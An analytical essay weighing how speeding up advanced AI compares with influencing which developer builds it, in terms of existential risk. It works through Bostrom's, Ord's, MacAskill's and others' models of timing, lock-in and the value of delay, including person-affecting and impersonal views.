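# Speeding up advanced AI versus choosing who builds it: comparing the two effects on existential risk

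## The claim and what has to be compared

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work or more. Some people who study this think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Actions meant to reduce that risk can change when advanced AI arrives, who builds it first, and who has the power to stop the builder. An engineer who joins the most careful company, or a foundation that funds it, makes that company more likely to lead but probably also brings advanced AI closer. Whether this reduces the risk overall depends on how much the arrival date matters compared with who builds it.

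Some people who reason about the very long run think a few years either way are negligible, so they focus on who builds advanced AI and under what oversight. Others regard lost years as the main harm. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described the split in a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. The post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, compares a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. Under caution, the worst outcomes come from building in a rush, and the remedy is coordination and time. Under competition, the main concern is which governments and companies are first in line when the technology arrives. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both and noticed that they often recommend opposite actions. For example, speeding up a favoured laboratory can help under competition but is harmful under caution. He also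 feared that people would adopt the competition frame for poor reasons, because they enjoy helping the good guys beat the bad guys, are too sure which ones the good guys are, and find the work exciting and well paid. These motives are a reason to check carefully the claim that who builds AI matters more than a few years' difference in timing, though they do not make it false.

### The claim at its strongest

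The claim is best argued from the length of the future. If humanity survives, its descendants might go on for a hundred million years or far longer. Three years gained at the start of a hundred million are only three parts in a hundred million, while a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would lose the whole future. Even a slight change in the chance of catastrophe therefore matters more than the date itself.

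The next part of the argument concerns who builds the AI. A company that will stop to repair a dangerous fault runs a lower risk than one that will ship regardless, and the risk may also be lower if a regulator or an independent board can halt the company. If so, the chance of catastrophe depends directly on which company leads and what oversight it works under.

The last step is to consider what one person or organisation can change. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said he would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal. But he expected only a slight slowdown if everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies, because the remaining players want to win, do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and would take up the investment and much of the talent.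 He thought the departure would be bad on net, because the world would lose the things that only a competitive company can do, such as making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. Karnofsky disclosed that he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano had put a related view to Open Philanthropy years before. He thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of the work it paid for sped up AI, because it might push the field in a safer direction.

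The strong claim allows that faster AI development may raise existential risk, but holds that the harm from any speedup one can cause is small compared with the good one can do by influencing who builds the AI. Supporting this claim requires numbers, or at least ranges, for both effects.

### Four terms, with everyday examples

*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe, even if it killed no one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a narrower definition, under which a catastrophe is existential if it kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero.

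*Transition risk*, written P, is the one-off chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to the risk facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The surgery could kill the patient, who faces that danger once, on the day of the operation. Waiting does not in itself change the danger, but a better surgeon or a better method would reduce it.

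*Background hazard*, written h, is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids, while the world waits for advanced AI. It corresponds to the patient's heart disease. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but it adds up over time. This is why *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice to surgery rather than Russian roulette, where a player who declines to play faces no risk.

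The two kinds of risk respond to time differently. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of surviving t years of waiting is (1 − h)^t. With a hypothetical hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, twenty years of waiting carries about a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If P is the chance that the arrival of advanced AI then causes a catastrophe, the chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival is (1 − h)^t × (1 − P).

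*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction in its title to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with time exposed, which is a reason to end the exposure soon. A step risk comes from a transition, and whether to hurry or wait depends on the case. Advanced AI involves both, because delaying the transition prolongs exposure to other dangers, just as a patient who waits for a better surgeon goes on living with heart disease.

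A *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a hospital hires a nurse over an applicant who was nearly as good, the nurse's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the two would have done on the ward, plus whatever the second applicant now does elsewhere. Similarly, if a company reaches advanced AI one month before its nearest rival would have done in a world without that company, its existence has brought the date forward by one month, however many years the work took. Both sides of the comparison have to be measured this way, because doing so can shrink the harm of joining a fast company and can equally shrink the good of joining a careful one.

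### Three ways in which acceleration can matter

Acceleration, Δt, is the number of years by which an action brings advanced AI forward. Changing the date can affect the future in three separate ways, and much of the confusion about the claim comes from treating them as one. The closest thing to a published list of them is in an earlier Bostrom paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which examines what would follow if developers shared more of their code and science. Bostrom considers what openness does by speeding AI up separately from what it does by making the race between developers closer.

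If advanced AI goes well, speeding it up makes its benefits start Δt years sooner. On the impersonal view, which counts possible future people alongside the living, this gain is a minute share of everything at stake, so the claim holds. Bostrom agrees that starting the benefits earlier is not clearly significant on such a view, and that the focus belongs on existential risk. The gain is not so small on the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. Almost 1 per cent of the human population dies each year, and someone who dies the year before a cure gets nothing from the next hundred million years. Anyone who uses the claim is therefore taking a side between these ethical views, whether or not they realize it.

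**The transition risk and the background hazard.** If advanced AI arrives earlier, safety researchers have less time to work out how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and governments and other institutions have less time to prepare. Call r the rate of safety progress, the proportion by which P falls for each year that arrival is later. Speeding up arrival by a year gives up a year of this progress, but it also removes a year of exposure to h, provided that advanced AI reduces the other dangers once it is here, a condition Bostrom states explicitly. A later arrival could also be more abrupt and more dangerous because of overhang, a stock of unused computing power, money or methods that lets progress jump once a delay ends. Christiano, in the same conversation with Open Philanthropy, was highly uncertain which way the total effect on existential risk would go.

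Three years are trivial compared with the length of the future, but if those years would have lowered P by one percentage point, the loss through this channel is one per cent of the entire future. A defender of the claim must show either that a few years hardly change P and h or that the changes roughly cancel, and neither follows from the size of the cosmos.

**The order of arrival.** Acceleration rarely affects all companies equally. Speeding up one company changes its position relative to the others, and so does sharing its methods with them. The developer gap, D, is the difference in P between a less cautious and a more cautious developer arriving first. The leader shift, Δq, is the change an action makes in the probability that the more cautious developer arrives first. By changing who arrives first, an action reduces existential risk by roughly D × Δq. If the less cautious developer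 would run a risk four percentage points higher (an invented figure) and an action raises the more cautious developer's chance of arriving first by one percentage point, existential risk falls by 0.04 percentage points.

The positive case for the claim depends on this channel, so we can't also assume that acceleration leaves it unchanged. Acceleration meant to help a careful company may draw in rivals or shrink the lead that would have let the company pause. In Bostrom's example, making a finished system safe takes six more months of work. A company well ahead can take that time, but one with a close rival may have to choose between doing the work and keeping its lead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper that models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety, finds that splitting the field among more firms raises both the total speed and the risk when one of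 them succeeds.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours says that a faster company might lower the risk by keeping less cautious projects out of the field, but that this reasoning applies only if there is an unusually responsible company to back. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up AI development, with exceptions.

Bostrom's 2017 paper calls the effects of faster development relatively weak beside the other strategic effects of openness, because he expected a little more openness to have only a modest influence on speed, making Δt small. This does not endorse the whole claim, since he did not argue that a year of acceleration would do little once somebody had caused it. Expecting a small Δt and expecting a full year to matter little lead to different advice for a government, or for a company large enough to move the date by a year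 on its own.

### The main positions

Some people think time matters most, because safety research is behind and each year of acceleration takes away a year it needs. Others think the outcome depends on how the leading developers behave, especially whether the first few can deal with one another in good faith and keep reckless newcomers out. Both views appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of answers from eleven unnamed experts. A third group thinks neither a few years nor a change of leader matters much, since no developer is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban, and Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the milder point that a race to align AI first makes little practical difference while nobody knows how to align it. A fourth group favors speed because people are dying now, about 170,000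 a day according to Bostrom's 2026 paper, which takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

Most of this disagreement is about magnitudes. People who want more time expect r to be large. People who focus on which developer is leading expect D to be large, while those who trust no developer expect D to be near zero and P to be high whoever wins. The fourth group's case depends instead on whose interests count, so better forecasts alone would not persuade it to adopt the impersonal view.

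### The estimates that the comparison needs

Backing a careful developer lowers existential risk when the gain through the leader exceeds any loss through the date. Finding out whether it does takes six estimates, each of which leans on the ones before it:

1. What a few years are worth against a permanent difference in how the future goes, on the impersonal view and on the person-affecting view.
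2. What a year earlier or later does to the risk. This needs the transition risk P, the rate of safety progress r and the background hazard h, with an allowance for overhang.
3. The developer gap D: how much P really differs between the companies that might arrive first.
4. How far ownership and outside oversight change P for a given company, since a careful company can change hands or lose its nerve under commercial pressure.
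5. The counterfactual effect of a single action on the date (Δt) and on the leader (Δq), for actors as different as one engineer and a large investor.
6. How rivals respond, because support for one developer may speed up all of them and use up the lead it was meant to create.

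## What a few years are worth against a permanent difference

The first estimate is how many years of delay would be worth accepting to lower existential risk by one percentage point. On the impersonal view, the usual answer comes from "Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom 2003), which begins with an argument for hurrying and ends by reversing its conclusion.

### From lives lost per second to years of delay

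Stars are burning now, and nobody is using their energy. A civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could use that energy to support people, so a later start means fewer people ever live. Bostrom assumed that the supercluster has about 10^13 stars and that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computing operations a second from each one. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^17 operations a second or fewer. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also counted only biological humans, at 10^10 per star, and still found a loss of more than 10^13 potential lives a second.

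A catastrophe that stops humanity from ever colonising space would lose far more lives than a delay, which loses only the lives that could have been lived during it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. So although these figures make speeding up technology look better than almost anything else a person could do, they give even more reason to prevent such a catastrophe. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

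If 0.01 of the future is worth more than 10^7 years, one year is worth less than 0.01 / 10^7 = 10^−9 of the future, or one part in a billion. Three years of acceleration therefore gain at most three parts in a billion, and an increase in existential risk of three in a billion would cancel that gain.

This supports the claim about the years themselves. But if speeding up AI by three years raised existential risk by only one in ten million, the harm would be more than thirty times the benefit of starting earlier, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

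Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, which provides a separate check on what a few years are worth. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, each year more galaxies move beyond the range of anything leaving Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculated that the region humanity can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now visible. A light signal sent a year later reaches about one light year less far, on today's scale of distances, so the radius shrinks by about one part in 16.5 billion a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast, by about one part in 5.5 billion a year.

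That agrees with *The precipice* (Ord 2020), which puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. Ord too thought the loss far too slow to justify a rush to the stars. At his rate, one percentage point of risk is worth about 50 million years of waiting. The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits would have to be recalculated if the expansion were not accelerating.

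Other assumptions change the rate far more than the astronomy does. If humanity lasts only a million years, which is typical for a species, a year is worth a millionth of the future. If humanity still faced, say, a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year after advanced AI arrived, it could expect to last only about a hundred more years, and each would be worth about a hundredth of the future. Someone who discounts value by 3 per cent for every year it is postponed, purely because it comes later, would think a one-year delay loses nearly 3 per cent of the future's value.

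| Assumption | Worth of one year, as a share of the future | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of reachable galaxies, from Ord | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Rate implied by Bostrom | less than 1 in 1 billion | over 10 million years |
| Humanity lasts a million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| A hazard of 1 per cent a year never goes away | 1 in 100 | 1 year |
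| Later value counts 3 per cent less each year | 1 in 34 | 4 months |

Most moral philosophers reject the discounting in the last row because it treats people as less important for being born later. The row above it is harder to dismiss, because the usual rate assumes that humanity will one day be safe enough to last a very long time. Anyone who doubts this should put a higher value on the next few years.

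### Why permanence matters so much

A year's head start sounds permanent, since humanity would stay a year ahead of where it would have been. To see why it is still worth so little, Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Let v₀ be the value of a year at today's level, v₁ the value of a year at the level humanity reaches at the very end, and Δt the number of years by which all progress moves forward. If the end date stays where it was, the gain is approximately

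(v₁ − v₀) × Δt.

The value of a one-year advance does not depend on how long humanity lasts, because the advance swaps one year at today's level for one more year at the final level. Reducing existential risk, by contrast, multiplies the value of the entire future. If the chance of surviving the near-term dangers rises from 80 to 81 per cent, the expected value of everything afterwards rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.25 per cent. For a species with a million years ahead of it, Ord finds a one-year advance about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the improvement would be much easier to achieve.

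Even the gain of one good year from faster progress depends on whether humanity's end date stays fixed. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord considers what happens if the end comes sooner too. The Sun will burn out on the same date whatever people do, but a civilisation that destroys itself with a weapon of its own invention will do so sooner if it invents everything sooner. In that case, a one-year advance removes a year at today's level without adding one later, so the change in value is −v₀ × Δt, where v₀ is the current value per year and Δt is the length of the advance. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

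Ord shows that a history of rising living standards can't establish that progress is good overall, since the same progress may have brought humanity's end closer without anyone noticing. He does not conclude that progress is bad or try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

His advance is also idealised, because science, law, morals and everything else move forward together. Speeding up AI moves one technology ahead of the rest, including the research and institutions meant to keep it safe. That could do much more harm than his formulas indicate, or much more good if AI protects people from other dangers. Either way, the large effect would come from changing humanity's chance of survival or the kind of future it gets, and the year saved would still add little by comparison.

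### Does it matter for long who builds it?

The same test applies to the choice of developer. As an invented example, suppose a careful company wins the race and the world is 10 per cent better for thirty years as a result. Then rivals catch up, governments change the rules, and the victory has no further effect. If all years are equally valuable, the benefit is worth three years, the same as a three-year head start. In a future of a billion years, each is worth three parts in a billion, so if the head start is negligible, this victory is too.

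The result is very different if the improvement is permanent. A 10 per cent improvement is then worth 10 per cent of the whole future, and even a one-in-a-million chance of making things 1 per cent better for ever is worth ten years.

A developer can make a lasting difference by avoiding a catastrophe that another developer would have caused. The developer gap D measures this difference, which easily passes the test because extinction is permanent, even if everyone would otherwise have forgotten the company within fifty years. A developer might also influence a *lock-in*, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave once it enters. D captures a lock-in only when the result is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, so it excludes a permanent arrangement that makes the future 5 per cent worse, even though that loss is enormous.

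The philosopher William MacAskill and co-authors keep the two effects apart in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let S be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action that moves these from S₀ and K₀ to S₁ and K₁ changes the expected value of the future by

(S₁ − S₀) × K₀ + S₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from lower risk, and the second is the gain from a better future if humanity survives. In their example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the chance of this from 1 per cent to zero. It would also make life permanently more authoritarian and less varied, reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. With K₀ set to 1, the total is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the government does more harm than good even though it removes the risk. A company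 with excellent safety engineers and a plan to keep power for itself could do more harm than good in the same way.

Bostrom has defended concentrating on the first term. He suggests that likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, with many good civilisations gradually approaching the best possible course. MacAskill and co-authors find this hard to believe of a world ruled by an immortal dictator, who might learn what is right and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. They also think different groups might divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the future's value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

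Two mechanisms could make the effects of what people do this century last for millions of years. The first is an AI system that enforces a constitution. Human officials die and are replaced by people with different ideas, but an AI enforcer could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with an earlier version to check that its goals had not drifted. The second is the division of space. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, for example by surrounding it with dust or threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first groups to settle would keep their territory, and their values would persist there.

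Temporary power could also become permanent. A dictator whose rule is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive within those twenty years and make the dictatorship impossible to overthrow. This matters for the choice of developer because a company that leads for only a few years could still be ahead when AGI arrives.

One serious reason to doubt all of this is that empires, religions and revolutions that seemed permanent have faded or changed beyond recognition, and perhaps everything short of extinction eventually will. MacAskill and co-authors reply in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the mechanisms for lock-in are new. They judge, without a calculation, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Nobody has built an AI that could enforce a constitution for a century, let alone a million years, and it is a conjecture that defenders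 would have the advantage in a war between stars.

For someone deciding which developer to support, though, it is probably harder to know which company would bring about a better lock-in than to show that lock-in is likely enough to matter. A year is worth so little that a one-in-a-thousand chance of lock-in would be enough to outweigh a few years. But if a supporter has no idea which company would do better, the expected gain is zero however long the lock-in lasts. A company that takes great care over accidents may have no better plan than its rivals for sharing power, and its owners or its government may be the ones who decide. Lock-in also doesn't always favour developer choice over timing. MacAskill and co-authors count slowing AGI down among the ways to improve a lock-in, since people would have longer to think before making decisions they can't reverse.

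### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the ethics and economics of AI, accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life, but denies that it applies in the same way to AI. AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity could still build a civilisation among the stars. If those systems had experiences or preferences that mattered, the universe would still contain a vast amount of value. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, has no obvious reason to share. He grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, for example that the AI systems would not be conscious or would create immense suffering, but says that people rarely make that argument in detail.

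He is right that human extinction and an empty universe are different things. MacAskill and co-authors make the related point that if only the survival of some civilisation with human origins mattered, there would be little long-term reason to work on AI safety, because a civilisation of AI systems would count as one.

Critics reply that Barnett has assumed the hardest part of his argument, since nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious or whether what they want will be worth anything. Human generations disagree with one another, but they share genes and much of their culture, so people today have some reason to expect their descendants to care about similar things. Barnett answers that AI systems trained on human writing may not be so alien, and that, given the uncertainty, a civilisation of them could also turn out better than a human one.

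Suppose a future run by AI systems after a takeover would be worth 90 per cent as much as one in which humanity kept control. One percentage point of takeover risk would then reduce the future's expected value by only about 0.1 per cent. If each year of delay loses one part in a billion, that reduction still equals the loss from a million years of delay. Barnett's objection therefore defeats the argument only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or if the AI-run future is better. For a delay of a few years to matter more than a percentage point of takeover risk, the two values would have to match to within a few parts in ten million. Complete ignorance might justify treating them as equal, but it seems a weak basis for assuming so close a match.

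Barnett's other objection is that the distant effects are too uncertain to base the comparison on. Safety research might make AI systems kinder to people alive now without predictably influencing anyone's values in a billion years. If so, it is unfair to compare the short-term benefit of faster AI with a supposed long-term benefit of safer AI. Faster AI could also have long-term effects. He gives the example of a push for larger populations now, which could make larger populations more likely later, a result some utilitarians would welcome.

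The objection is sound as a demand for consistency, so a supporter of the careful company has to explain why the company's effects would last. The main explanation is lock-in, since the generation that builds AGI would have far more influence over what follows than the generations living under it. However, Barnett's population example doesn't show that getting AI a few years sooner is valuable in itself. If faster AI permanently changed the number of people, the benefit would come from that lasting change, and an action that produced the same change without speeding up AI would be just as good.

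### If only living people count

The answer is different on the person-affecting view, as Bostrom recognized in 2003. If nobody alive today will reach the long future, extinction costs existing people the rest of their ordinary lives, about 40 years each on average. He considered that loss terrible, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. If living people have even a small chance of reaching that future, they need it to arrive before they die, so speed competes seriously with safety as a priority.

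His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence turns this into a calculation. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person another 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

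(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. On these assumptions, a person who wanted only to live as long as possible would prefer building superintelligence, even with a 90 per cent chance of immediate death, to never building it, because the 10 per cent chance of survival gives 140 expected years of life.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If successful AI extended remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a threshold of 33 per cent. If it also made those years twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections or allow people to copy their minds, but this assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing in time to help people alive today.

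The calculation also treats all years of life as equally valuable, so an extra century counts as much at age 900 as at age 30. Someone who would rather be sure of seeing their children grow up than gamble on living for a thousand years would set the threshold much lower.

The 97 per cent threshold also assumes that the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Launching at a risk of 96 per cent gives an expected 56 years of life, only 16 more than never launching. If a few years of work could halve the risk, launching afterwards would give people who survived the wait about 730 years. The threshold therefore doesn't justify launching today at such a risk. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he finds some delay worthwhile in many cases, though usually less than ten years.

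None of this contradicts what he wrote in 2003, because the calculation sets aside the impersonal view. On that view, a 97 per cent chance of extinction would amount to losing nearly everything.

About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If safe advanced AI would have saved them all, then on the person-affecting view a year of delay is about as bad for living people as a 0.75 percentage point increase in extinction risk. That makes a year several million times more valuable than it is at Bostrom's 2003 rate. Barnett has used similar arithmetic to argue against a ten-year pause. If the pause cut the risk by one percentage point, from 2 per cent to 1, some 680 million people, over 8 per cent of the population, would die during it.

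The same gain from choosing a better developer can therefore be huge or modest. In the earlier invented example, backing the more cautious developer lowered existential risk by 0.04 percentage points. On the impersonal view, that is worth a delay of at least 400,000 years. For people alive now, it is worth about nineteen days, so delaying advanced AI by a month to secure it would leave them worse off, unless the delay itself made the AI safer.

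## What a year earlier or later does to the risk

On the impersonal view, a year is worth less than a billionth of the future, so the case for or against acceleration depends on how a year's change in timing affects existential risk. Waiting lowers the transition risk P but prolongs exposure to the background hazard h.

### A minimal timing model

Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom mentions among the earlier work on timing. Suppose advanced AI arrives T years from now. Until then the background hazard h is the same every year, and a successful arrival ends it. The transition risk starts at P₀ and shrinks at the rate of safety progress r, so that

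P(T) = P₀ × exp(−rT).

The chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival is then

exp(−hT) × (1 − P(T)).

For small hazards, exp(−hT) is almost the same as the (1 − h)^T used earlier, and it makes the next step easier. Each extra year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion h. It also lowers P by about rP, which raises the second factor by a proportion rP/(1 − P). The best arrival date is the one at which the two effects cancel:

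rP/(1 − P) = h, which rearranges to P = h/(r + h).

Before that date another year of waiting improves the odds, and after it another year makes them worse. If arrival is already close, bringing it forward by one year raises existential risk by about

rP − h(1 − P).

The first term is the safety progress lost, and the second is the background hazard avoided. The second term includes the factor 1 − P because escaping a nuclear war does no lasting good if the AI then causes a catastrophe.

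Suppose, using invented numbers, that the transition risk is 20 per cent and the background hazard is 0.2 per cent a year. If r, the share of transition risk that a year of safety progress removes, is 10 per cent, speeding up AI by a year loses 2 percentage points of safety progress and avoids 0.16 points of background hazard, so existential risk rises by about 1.8 points. If r is 1 per cent, the lost progress is only 0.2 points and the net increase is about 0.04. If r is below 0.8 per cent, speeding up AI reduces existential risk.

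Even the increase of 0.04 points far outweighs the value of the year itself. It is about as large as the gain from backing the more cautious developer in the earlier invented example, so that gain would offset the risk added by a whole year of acceleration if r is 1 per cent, but by only about eight days if r is 10 per cent.

With the same inputs, the best date can be many years away even when waiting for it adds little to the chance of survival. If r is 10 per cent, the best date is about 23 years away, when P has fallen to 2 per cent, and waiting until then raises the chance of survival from 80 per cent to nearly 94. Lowering r to 1 per cent only brings the best date forward to 18 years away, but it cuts the gain from waiting to less than half a percentage point.

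The best date also depends on whose survival counts. A government that puts its risk of being destroyed in war at 1 per cent a year has a much higher h than humanity as a whole. With r at 10 per cent, that government would do best to launch once P fell to about 9 per cent. Humanity, with a hazard of perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, would do best to wait until P fell to about 1 per cent.

The model favors acceleration by assuming that the yearly hazard h disappears once advanced AI arrives. If a yearly hazard h′ remains, an earlier arrival avoids only the difference between h and h′, and it avoids nothing if AI makes the world more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a world run by transformative AI in which the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption, so faster growth brings more danger. If extra consumption loses its value to people quickly enough, a benevolent planner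 would accept very little of this risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

### Months late and years early

A constant r means safety work cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion every year. Bostrom drops this assumption in his 2026 paper. In his model, Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system capable of full AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and launch. During Phase 1, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In Phase 2 they can study the real system, run it under restrictions, look for faults and use its own abilities to speed up the work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at the start of Phase 2, then slower progress as the easy problems run out.

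The table shows one of his scenarios, starting from a risk of 20 per cent. He assumed the lengths and rates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% |
| Burst at the start of Phase 2 | 3.6 months | 70% | 10.8% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% |
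| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% |
| Fundamental research | no limit | 2% | falls slowly |

The burst removes slightly more risk in under four months than Phase 1 does in five years. At these rates, one month at the start of Phase 2 cuts the risk by about the same proportion as two years of Phase 1. If speeding up a careful company by a year gave it even one extra month to pause with the finished system, the speedup would be worth it.

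For this scenario, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts about nine months. If the decision-maker can also choose the length of Phase 1, the best plan is to skip it and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. He advises moving quickly through Phase 1 and slowly after it.

The first half of that advice does not carry over to existential risk. Bostrom's paper considers only people alive now, so the harm of waiting is ordinary death, at 2.5 per cent a year. That rate is more than ten times the background hazard in the example above, and it makes the best delay much shorter. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay is eight months in his single-phase model, compared with 23 years in the minimal model.

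The two-phase scenario changes in the same way. With a pause of 1.3 years, the risk at launch is about 8.1 per cent if Phase 1 takes its full five years and 10.5 per cent if Phase 1 is skipped. Background hazard, at 0.1 per cent a year, adds only about half a point over those five years. On the impersonal view, skipping Phase 1 therefore raises the total risk by nearly two points, unless it also allows a longer pause. The idea that time is worth most once the system exists does carry over.

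The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects even to the calculation that counts only people alive today. He says many of them care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

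A fixed launch date is also a poor plan when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds tests to his model, one each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 per cent. In the scenario shown in the table, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from about 20 per cent to 17. These averages are high because he now supposes that the starting risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. In another scenario, the tests shorten the pause by two years because some systems are launched early after good results. The tests don't help if the people in charge launch regardless of the results.

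### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more favourable case for speed, using a model of technology in general. Each level of technology has its own yearly hazard. Knowing how to engineer viruses raises the hazard, and knowing how to make vaccines quickly lowers it. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never destroys itself is exp(−X).

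Technology in the model passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each level. If the hazard is 0.2 per cent a year for fifty years and then disappears because defences have caught up, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90 per cent. At double the speed, the same hazard lasts only 25 years, and the chance of survival rises to 95 per cent.

A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument that faster progress reduces risk fails if the danger peaks high enough. In the basic model the argument still holds, because moving quickly through a period reduces risk most when the danger is greatest. The commenter would be right if faster progress itself increased the danger.

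In this model, stopping technological progress would not prevent catastrophe, since any constant hazard destroys civilisation eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might drop, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. If the hazard never falls towards zero at any level of technology, catastrophe is certain, and speeding up temporarily does not change that.

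All of this, like Ord's formulas for advancing progress, assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology multiplies the danger while safety measures, which improve on their own schedule, divide it by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent, but if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Speeding up AI alone is much closer to this counterexample than to speeding up everything together.

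In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the possible mismatch by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They are also describing the pace of technology once AI does the research, and that pace might be the same if AI arrived earlier. But an earlier arrival would give institutions less time to prepare for it.

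In their main model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a government respond to the danger. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to spend more on safety. The hazard can then rise for a while and later fall, much as pollution does in some growing economies. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, provided that governments do respond. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the theory, accepts that richer societies would want to spend more on safety, but warns that other equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn the rest of the conclusions.

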